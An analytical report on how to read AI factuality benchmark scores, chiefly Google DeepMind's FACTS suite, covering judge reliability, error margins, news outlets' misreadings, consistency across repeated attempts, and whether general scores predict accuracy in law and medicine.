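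Legal and medical studies also show that a judge's reliability depends on what it grades and whom it is compared with. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge's marks for a correct result correlated with human reviewers' marks at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on those written by models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The agreement rate therefore depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions.

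Automated judges that check facts are often stricter than people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's grades with human grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge failed 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and passed only 3% of the incorrect ones. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator considered supported, which the study attributes to a stricter standard for overstated claims. GPT-5's many rejections on FACTS Grounding may have a similar cause. If so, some of them reflect a different standard rather than a misreading of the document.

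### What the confidence intervals leave out

The published 95% confidence intervals cover a different source of error. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked, and another selection would have given a slightly different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual margin for this sampling error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Gemini 3 Pro on Parametric, this gives 1.96 × √(0.764 × 0.236 / 2,104) = 1.8 points, the same as the published margin. The margins for Search and Grounding also match the formula closely. For Multimodal, the formula gives 2.5 points, but the published margin is 3.6, about what the formula would give for half as many questions. Perhaps Cheng and colleagues averaged the margins of the public and private sets.

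These margins don't account for judge error. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the margins, but a judge that wrongly fails a fifth of good responses would still do so. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual intervals are calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct, and Fiedler asks researchers to state which sources of chance variation their intervals cover.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula that combines the sampling error with the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. For Gemini 3 Pro on Grounding, the corrected accuracy would be (69.0 − 41.9) / (78.0 − 41.9) = 75%. The margin of error would grow from 2.1 points to between 11 and 15, depending on how often the two judges err on the same responses. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small validation sample, so grading more responses by hand would reduce it far more than adding questions to the test.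 Even this wider interval is valid only if the judges' error rates for Gemini 3 Pro are the same as in that sample, and o3's score gives reason to doubt that they are.

Outside researchers can no longer reproduce the original grading through Google's public interface. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Search judge, on 1 June 2026 (Google, 2026). Since 1 December, it has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anyone who runs the public questions now has to use at least some different judges. The last change of judges and instructions on Grounding moved scores by several times the published margin of error.

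## What an average below 70% says about a single answer

News outlets presented Gemini 3 Pro's average of 68.8% as a measure of how often chatbots answer everyday questions correctly. 80 Level's headline was *Google Revealed That Best AI Chatbots Are Barely 69% Accurate*, and ProPakistani's *Google Confirms AI Chatbots Are Still Getting 1 Out of 3 Answers* described the score as roughly one wrong answer in three. In Business Insider's *Google researchers find the best AI model is 69% right*, an editor wrote that a reporter whose stories were "69% accurate" would lose their job. VentureBeat called the result a "70% factuality ceiling" and advised companies to assume that the raw model might be wrong roughly a third of the time. Google DeepMind made no claim in its launch post about how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use.

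Applying the benchmark average to a user's next question requires several assumptions. The test questions have to resemble what people ask, and people have to need the four skills equally often. The model Kaggle tested has to be the product people use, and errors have to be spread evenly across questions. Calling every failed response "wrong" also assumes that each one contains a falsehood, which is the easiest assumption to check.

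### Failed responses and false ones

A response can fail a FACTS test because the model declined to answer or left something out. Cheng and colleagues' detailed results make it possible to remove most of these cases. For Parametric and Search, the table below counts only wrong answers, and for Multimodal it counts only responses with a contradiction. For Grounding it counts every failure, because the results don't separate unsupported claims from vague replies. All figures are percentages of responses:

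| Model | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Grounding | Average | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 31.0 | 26.9 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.4 | 9.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 25.7 | 54.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 55.5 | 9.9 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 48.7 |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro gave false or unsupported responses about equally often. The gap between their FACTS Scores comes mainly from trivia questions that GPT-5 mini declined to answer. The newspapers' reasoning would instead imply that GPT-5 mini is wrong more than half the time and Gemini 3 Pro less than a third of the time.

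Judge errors aside, even 27% is a high estimate of how often Gemini 3 Pro said something false in these tests, because the Grounding failures can include true statements.

### Test questions and everyday questions

Many of the questions started from real interests, which is a reason to treat them as realistic. Cheng and colleagues took the Parametric questions from topics that many users care about, and chose the Multimodal questions to reflect real queries. Some Grounding requests also read like messages to a chatbot. In one, the writer mentions a sister in New York, then asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for human window washers.

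The designers then made the collection less typical by favouring rare topics and hard questions. Software or a Gemini model generated three of the four Search subsets, which contain 1,556 of the 1,884 questions. One question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years, which few people would need to know.

Some of the choices made the tests easier than real work, though. Cheng and colleagues told the people who wrote Grounding requests to avoid anything that needs expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. An accountant who asks a model to reconcile two tables in an annual report is setting a harder task than the test covers. The score could therefore understate a model's accuracy for someone who asks common trivia questions and overstate it for the accountant.

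### What the weights do

Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows how often people need each skill. They also prevent the test with the most questions from dominating the score. But a person who never uploads a picture has no reason to count Multimodal, and someone whose chatbot always searches the web could drop Parametric as well. The table shows what happens to five models:

| Model | All four tests | Without Multimodal | Grounding and Search only |
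|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 73.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 55.3 | 67.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads in every column, but its lead over Claude 4.5 Opus shrinks from 17.5 points to about 9. GPT-5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro when the Multimodal score is excluded. Depending on the weights, Gemini 3 Pro's average could be anywhere from 46.1% (its Multimodal score) to 83.8% (its Search score).

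VentureBeat gives more useful advice before it reaches the one-third rule: a company should look at Grounding for a customer support bot and at Search for a research assistant. It also says developers must connect their models to a search tool or a document store, which is sound advice, but its evidence is less convincing. It cites Gemini 3 Pro's 83.8% on Search and 76.4% on Parametric, but the two tests use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much searching helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9% and 63.2%, which by the same reasoning would make search nearly useless. The near-perfect scores that Haas and colleagues reported for models using search tools on SimpleQA Verified are better evidence.

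### The comparison with a reporter

Cheng and colleagues report no human score on any of the four tests. People checked the reference answers, but checking an answer is easier than finding it. So the FACTS results can't show whether models are more or less accurate than people on the same tasks.

Business Insider's comparison doesn't fit Parametric well, because the model can't look anything up. Editors don't expect reporters to know the boiling point of triphosgene from memory. Search and Grounding are closer to a reporter's job, which involves finding facts and representing documents accurately.

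"69% accurate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that 69% of the statements in a reporter's stories are true, or that 69% of the stories contain no errors. Suppose each story makes 20 factual claims and the reporter gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Then only 67% of the stories are free of errors (0.98²⁰), although just one claim in 50 is wrong. Grounding grades whole responses too, so its 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mean that 31% of the model's statements lacked support.

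The editor still has a good practical point, because a newspaper couldn't print articles if three in ten contained an unsupported claim. Even the 83.8% score on Search would be far too low for unchecked copy. A good reporter can also tell an editor which facts are uncertain, but a model gets no credit for doing that in its FACTS Score.

### Scores after December 2025

The newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed new leaders on three of the tests on 25 March 2026:

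| Test | Best in December 2025 (%) | Best on 25 March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 74.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 76.2 (GPT-5.2) |
| Multimodal | 46.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Parametric | 76.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 78.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Search | 83.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 85.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| FACTS Score | 68.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 67.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

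The best scores on three tests rose by about two points, yet the top average fell by one. A drop in Grounding may explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's four scores add up to 270.8 (4 × 67.71), of which Search and Parametric account for 164.5, leaving 106.3 for Multimodal and Grounding. Since no model scored above 46.9% on Multimodal, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview must have scored at least 59.5% on Grounding. If it matched Gemini 3 Pro on Multimodal, its Grounding score was about 60%, down from 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's models would then have improved at recalling and finding facts for two releases in a row while getting worse at keeping to a document, at least according to the judges.

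These March figures call for some caution. The newsletter doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored higher at 68.8%, no longer led. Six days later, The Aggregate Digest named Gemini 2.5 Pro the Parametric leader with 63.21%, which contradicts its earlier listing.

Two similar averages three months apart are weak evidence for a ceiling at 70%. A company that used the best model for each test would already have averaged 70.3% in December and 71.9% in March. The last dated result is from March 2026, so the finding that no model scored above 70% doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

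### The tested model and the product

Kaggle tested the models through the developer interface (API), while most people use apps built around them. The best argument for ignoring this difference is that many companies build products on the same API, and VentureBeat was writing for those companies. App users also often can't tell which model they are getting.

Still, the difference can be large. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that its journalists found GPT-5.1 with Thinking, a longer-reasoning mode, the best choice for complex searches. On FACTS Search, GPT-5.1 came 14th of 15 with 62.4%. The journalists' impression from daily use is not a measurement, and it may also concern a different setup. Cheng and colleagues list the model as GPT-5.1, without a reasoning setting, and they gave it Brave's search engine rather than OpenAI's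 own search product.

A dispute in 2026 was about the same difference. In February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking language models about false claims its reporters were investigating. Just before publishing each fact check, the reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question through the developer interface, and in some cases they asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 of them before the fact checks were published. In one case, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

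Google replied that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel, which doesn't represent how most people use AI. It added that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also objected to testing through the developer interface, and pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos. This could matter a great deal, because a model that can't open a link has to guess what the picture shows.

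Google's retest is weaker evidence than it seems, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors. By then the fact checks were online, and a chatbot with web search could find them. Full Fact found that after it published its article on the Ryanair picture, all the models that had been wrong about it gave the right answer. To separate the effect of the product from that of the new information, someone would have to ask the app and the developer model the same question on the same day.

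The complaint about old models is also only partly right. Two of the three Gemini models were from the older 2.5 generation, but the third was Gemini 3.1 Pro. It made seven of the 33 errors from before publication, including mistaking a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. Other models also made some of those seven errors.

### Where the errors fall

The average is the right estimate of a model's chance of passing a question if all you know about the question is that it came from the FACTS suite. But people usually also know whether they are asking about a picture or a document, and whether the subject is obscure or in the news.

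Accuracy can vary greatly with the subject of the question. Tech Brew (2025) describes a BBC study in which AI assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving news stories, complicated timelines and detailed information such as tariffs. They also gave outdated answers about European leaders and the new pope. FACTS Search leaves out most questions of this kind.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), researchers at Forum AI asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This supports the newspapers' warning for political news, but the similarity to the FACTS failure rate of about one in three is a coincidence. Forum AI counted answers with any error, on a subject where facts change quickly,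 whereas almost a third of Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS failures came from Parametric and Search questions with fixed answers.

Full Fact found fewer problems when it asked a broader set of questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its own benchmark, the charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated responses to 22 of them, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The answers to many questions were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Models made errors by presenting old figures or policies as current, and by giving rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The risk of a wrong answer is therefore higher than the average suggests for a user in Scotland who asks about a benefit that differs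 between the nations, and lower for someone who asks about a settled fact.

### Right every time, or most of the time

Errors can also be uneven when a person asks the same question more than once. Consistency means giving materially the same answer each time, including when the wording changes. A score of 70% is compatible with very different degrees of it. Suppose that model A always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, while model B has a 70% chance of being right on every question, independently each time:

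| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Right at least once in four attempts | 70% | 99% |
| Right on all four attempts | 70% | 24% |
| Majority right in five attempts | 70% | 84% |

Asking model B the same question several times is useful because differing answers are a sign of a possible error, and the majority answer is right more often than a single one. Model A repeats its mistakes, so asking again doesn't help and may make the user more confident in a wrong answer. Model A is better for an automated process that runs the same task every day, if someone has first checked which tasks it can do.

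The FACTS Score can't distinguish between these models. Cheng and colleagues had the judge grade each Parametric response three times, but that tests the judge's consistency. To test the model's consistency, they would have had to ask it each question several times.

Real models show both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had AI agents attempt each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts, and its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was 46.89%, so most of its average came from tasks it could do reliably. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, more than any other model, but its rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was only 17.60%. These tasks involve carrying out a workflow rather than stating facts, but a single accuracy figure on a factual test would hide the same difference.

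### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 prompts, some of which include pictures. One has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count the mugs in front with no steam rising from them, of which there are four. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions, so a model also loses credit if it solves one version and fails another.

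The team collected mistakes that people had posted on social media and used them to define a list of basic skills, such as counting objects and following formatting rules. They then wrote new prompts, each testing a single skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed it at least once in four attempts. Each prompt also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model.

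The top five of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested did very well until the scoring required consistency:

| Measure | What earns credit | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A correct answer on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| family pass@4 | Success at least once over four attempts | 100% |
| family pass⁴ | Correct answers to all four versions on every attempt | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

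With four attempts at each of four versions, a model has to give 16 correct answers to pass a family on the strictest measure. If it had a 97% chance of being right each time, independently, it would pass 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). It would make about 65 mistakes in 2,176 answers and fail about 52 of the 136 families. The top five models failed only about 19 on average, so their errors must be concentrated in fewer families. They were right every time on most of the easy tasks and unreliable on a minority of them.

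Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Wrong answers on FACTS Multimodal can come from such errors or from gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing the genus of a butterfly.

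The less consistent models did far worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest gap and came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Press coverage of this test has already repeated the mistake that newspapers made with FACTS. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong. But one in thirteen is the share of families in which GPT-6.2 Astra made at least one mistake across all versions and attempts. On a single attempt at a single question, the top five models were wrong only 2% to 4% of the time, even though the questions were selected because leading models had failed them.

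## Whether a general score predicts accuracy in a specialised field

A hospital or law firm considering a language model can usually find the model's general scores long before it has tested the model on its own work. People use such scores to predict how often a model will be wrong in their field, which of several models will do best there, and whether a particular answer is right. A score can support one of these predictions without supporting the others.

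### Level, ranking and single answers

Suppose three models take a general test and two field tests, with these invented results:

| Model | General score | Tax law | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 75% |

In tax law, the general score ranks the models correctly but is 30 points too high for each of them. A firm could use it to choose model A, but would be badly mistaken to expect one wrong answer in five, because A gets half its answers wrong.

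In pharmacology, the three models average 70%, the same as on the general test, but their order is reversed. A hospital that chose model A for its general score would get the least accurate of the three on pharmacology.

A model's score in a specialised field doesn't show how likely a particular answer is to be right. For example, a model might correctly answer 90% of questions about common tax deductions and 10% of questions about obscure tax treaties. If a test has equal numbers of both, the model scores 50%, although its accuracy isn't 50% on either type of question.

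### From a general score to an error rate

Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on average across the four FACTS tests. To conclude that it would also be wrong about 31% of the time in medicine, one has to assume that:

1. medical questions resemble the test questions in kind and difficulty;
2. the model works with similar sources and tools;
3. the answers have a similar format, and whoever checks them applies a similar standard.

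Anyone who uses this error rate to decide whether the model is good enough for a specialised field also assumes that errors there do about as much harm as errors elsewhere.

Of the four tests, Grounding is closest to professional work, since about half of its documents are medical or legal and others concern finance. But its annotators avoided requests that need expert knowledge, and Jacovi and colleagues checked every request by hand and discarded any that needed it. One of the remaining documents explains how American appeals courts differ over federal marijuana prosecutions in states that allow medical use. The request is "What did the first circuit conclude?", which any careful reader can answer. A defence lawyer would want to know whether the ruling helps a client in another part of the country, which depends on how courts treat each other's decisions.

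The annotators also avoided questions about what an author intended, which lawyers often have to ask about a contract or a statute. Grounding therefore tests how well a model reads professional documents, but does not test the judgement that professionals apply to them.

Accuracy in a specialised field could be higher or lower than the FACTS Score because the questions differ. Parametric excludes every question that any of five open-weight models could answer, while much of what a pharmacist looks up in a day may be well-known facts that all five would get right.

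The benchmark's sources and tools differ from those in specialised fields too. Parametric uses only facts that appear in Wikipedia, and Search gives every model the same public search engine. Lawyers use databases of case law, and hospitals use drug references and patient records. A model connected to a good drug reference might do better than its Search score. Jacovi and colleagues removed documents whose scanned text was unreadable from Grounding, so a model that has to read scanned records might do worse than its Grounding score.

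Professional tasks also combine skills that FACTS tests separately. Cheng and colleagues write that practical uses, such as analysing financial reports, typically need both a supplied document and general knowledge. An analyst's question might require a model to read a report correctly and recall an outside fact. If Gemini 3 Pro did these as well as it did on Grounding (69.0%) and Parametric (76.4%), it would succeed at both 53% of the time, assuming the failures were independent. The separate scores don't show how much the failures overlap, so the success rate could be as low as 45% with the least possible overlap or as high as 69% with the most.

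The format of the answer affects the error rate even when the knowledge required is the same. Answers in Parametric and Search are names, dates or numbers, whereas a client may want a memo with dozens of claims. Tests also differ in how precise an answer must be. For the boiling point of triphosgene, any answer from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct in Parametric. Under the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, the test of professional knowledge, section and version numbers must match exactly. In one of the examples there, a model has to name the version of NumPy, a programming library, that introduced a certain feature, and "1.5" is marked wrong because the reference answer is "1.5.0".

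Whether an error rate is acceptable depends partly on what each error costs. Suppose a museum and a pharmacy each get 100 answers from a model, five of them wrong, and checking an answer costs $2. If an error costs the museum $10, checking everything costs $200 to prevent $50 of damage. If an error costs the pharmacy $1,000, the same $200 prevents $5,000 of damage. Only the museum can reasonably use the answers unchecked. Accuracy also counts all errors within a field equally, so a misspelled drug name and a tenfold overdose could each lower a model's score by one point.

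### Trivia and professional knowledge compared

Real results show how the level and the ranking can come apart. Parametric and AA-Omniscience are both closed-book tests with short answers, but one covers encyclopedia facts and the other professional and academic ones. Four models that took both tests had these results, with the number of wrong answers subtracted from the number of right ones in the last two columns. All figures are percentages of questions:

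| Model | Parametric accuracy | AA-Omniscience accuracy | Parametric, right minus wrong | AA-Omniscience, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 54 | 54 | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 39 | 25 | about 0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 39 | 25 | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 36 | −4 | 5 |

The models rank in the same order by accuracy on both tests, except that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie on AA-Omniscience. However, three of the models score 17 to 22 points lower on AA-Omniscience than on Parametric, while Claude 4.1 Opus scores about 3 points higher. Subtracting 20 points from Claude's Parametric score, in line with the other three models, would have predicted 13% instead of the actual 36%.

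Subtracting wrong answers also changes the ranking. Claude 4.1 Opus ranks last on Parametric but second on AA-Omniscience, ahead of Grok 4 and GPT-5.

The gaps don't measure how much harder professional knowledge is than trivia, because the two tests selected their difficult questions in different ways and AA-Omniscience told the models that abstaining was better than being wrong. Some models may also have run with different settings on the two tests. But anyone who uses a general score to predict accuracy in a specialised field faces the same kinds of differences.

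### Results in six fields

Jackson and colleagues also compared models within each of the six fields that AA-Omniscience covers. In the original results from November 2025, models from three laboratories led on the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

| Field | Highest index | Overall rank of that model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 1 |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 1 |
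| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 1 |
| Business | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 2 |
| Health | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model for their use case rather than take the overall leader. Grok 4 Fast's rankings support this, since it was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

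The table also gives some evidence that a general score predicts accuracy in a specialised field. The leading model in each of the six fields ranked among the top three of 36 models overall. A hospital that knew only the overall ranking could have narrowed its list to those three and still included the best model for health. Some of this agreement arises because the overall index includes the questions from every field.

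Chance may also explain part of the variation between fields. If each field had about 1,000 of the 6,000 questions, and a model got 39% of them right and 39% wrong, the 95% margin of error for its index in that field would be about 5.5 points either way. The top three models were within five points of each other overall, so some could have led a field by luck. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found the scores barely changed, but repeating the same questions doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions. For the 600 questions they published, the margin in a single field would be about 17 points, and they warn against using that set to compare fields.

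Their chart of the field results colours each model's score relative to the best and worst scores in the same field, and Artificial Analysis uses the same method for the current version, 1.1. A reader can easily find the best model for law but can't tell from the colours whether models know more about law than about health, because the leader gets the same green in both columns whether its index is 5 or 50. The chart is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for estimating an error rate.

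Even an exact score for law would measure recall of legal facts rather than the ability to do legal work. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Few lawyers would need to remember the answer, Faulkner County. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts that first became public in 2025, so the test barely covers recent changes in the law or in medical guidance. Many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, which makes it less useful to a lawyer in Germany.

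More recent models also vary by field. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on interpreting scientific images, with three attempts at each of 161 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in November 2026 with 64%, but it led in only three of the eight scientific fields. Each field has only about 20 tasks, so a score of 64% in one field has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. GPT-6 Astra was also close behind overall, with only two fewer tasks solved on all three attempts. Two models this close would often swap places from field to field even if they were equally good at everything.

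### Capable models that are unreliable

Jackson and colleagues also compared the Omniscience Index with the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's measure of general capability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they often guessed wrongly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, trailed the leading models on most general tests but scored higher on the Omniscience Index than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking.

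Among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, as expected if larger models store more facts. The hallucination rate, however, did not fall consistently with size. A general score is therefore likely to be a better predictor of how much a model knows than of how often it will guess.

Results from October 2026 are similar. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 an Intelligence Index of 58 and ranked Gemini 4 Argon sixth with 50. But Argon was only two points behind Opus 5.5 on the Omniscience Index, and it gave far fewer wrong answers. The Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience, so this comparison slightly understates the difference between general capability and factual reliability.

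### The case for relying on a general score

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is one reason to expect a general score to predict accuracy in a specialised field. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 421 model configurations, where one model can appear several times with different settings. The 12 benchmarks covered academic knowledge, coding and long documents, and four of them imitated paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. If scores follow a roughly normal distribution, then when two configurations are chosen at random, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another about 80% of the time.

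The professional benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as they did with each other. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain the observed correlations. The standard statistical tests supported one general ability, and the four professional benchmarks did not form a separate factor. This counts against the idea that professional work needs an ability that general benchmarks do not measure.

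Other studies report similar results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component explains 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, though this result is not fully independent of Zhu's because both studies use data from Artificial Analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

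General models have often matched or beaten models built for one field. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted to medicine, on medical exam questions. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a medical model is more accurate than a strong general one.

These are good reasons to use general scores to draw up a shortlist, but not to estimate error rates in a specialised field, because two sets of scores can be strongly correlated even when one is much lower. In the invented table, the general and tax law scores have a correlation of 1, although every tax law score is 30 points lower.

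A firm can turn a general score into an estimated error rate if it already has field results for several other models. In the tax example, it would subtract 30 points from a new model's general score. Real correlations are weaker, so real estimates are rougher. With a correlation of 0.79, and field scores that typically vary by 15 points between models, the estimate would typically be off by about 9 points:

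15 × √(1 − 0.79²) = 9.2

### Choosing between models that are close together

Much of the correlation comes from comparing old or weak models with new and strong ones. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%, so a large general component remains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* studied an earlier leaderboard and removed the effect of model size instead. This reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu.

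A company rarely chooses between a model from 2024 and one from 2026. It chooses between the current models of a few developers, which differ much less. If r is the correlation among all models, and the models on the shortlist vary only u times as much in general ability, the correlation on the shortlist is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.55. Of two models, the one with the higher general score would then be more accurate in the specialised field about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

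The FACTS results show how weak the relation can become. From the scores that Cheng and colleagues published for 15 models, one can calculate the rank correlation between each pair of tests:

| | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Multimodal | | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| Parametric | | | 0.23 |

The average correlation between model rankings on the FACTS tests is 0.25, far below the 0.79 that Zhu found across many more models. A model's rank on Grounding barely predicted its rank on Search, although both are FACTS tests. With only 15 models, each figure is imprecise, and values below about 0.5 could be due to chance. The filter for the Search questions may also have lowered the two Gemini 2.5 models' scores, but leaving them out raises the average only to 0.36. If one FACTS test predicts the order on another this poorly, there is little reason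 to expect the FACTS Score to show which of several similar models is more accurate in law or medicine.

A single average can also hide differences between models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that a few underlying skills explain most benchmark results, but that models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths.

To measure how much these extra dimensions help, Zhu withheld one professional benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors gave better predictions than a single general factor, though not with models based on decision trees, where the single factor did better. The gain was small, about 4% of the variation in the withheld scores. The other professional benchmarks stayed in the data, so this doesn't test whether academic scores alone would be enough to predict professional ones.

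A study by Wan and colleagues, which Zhu summarises, provides more direct evidence. They built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared how well these and general benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons. The study used only ten models, so the individual correlations are unreliable, but the result supports testing a model on work that resembles its intended use.

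### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

All these studies predict scores on one benchmark from scores on others. A high correlation between two benchmarks can't show that either measures what matters in a profession, because both might share the same flaw. For example, if both used exam questions that supplied all the relevant facts, their scores could correlate perfectly even though neither tested whether a model asks a patient for missing information.

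Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several aspects of it, including content validity, which is whether the tasks cover the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts later performance. A benchmark can have one without the other. For example, a vocabulary test might predict which students will do well in law school without covering any law.

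Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks that appeared at leading conferences up to 2024. Their results include:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
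| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. But the low share with complete real-world tasks matters for professional use, where a task usually includes working out what to ask and which sources to trust.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how a convenient source of questions can distort a prediction. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models have more trouble. This matters in a field like accounting, where figures are rarely chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

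By these standards FACTS is better than most of the benchmarks in the review. It defines factuality, reports its four parts separately, gives margins of error, and compares some of its judges with people. But it lacks evidence that its scores predict accuracy in specialised work. Cheng and colleagues do not compare the scores with how accurately the same models answer doctors' or lawyers' questions. They don't claim that the scores predict this, so the gap is a problem mainly for readers who use the scores that way.

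### Predicting whether one answer is right

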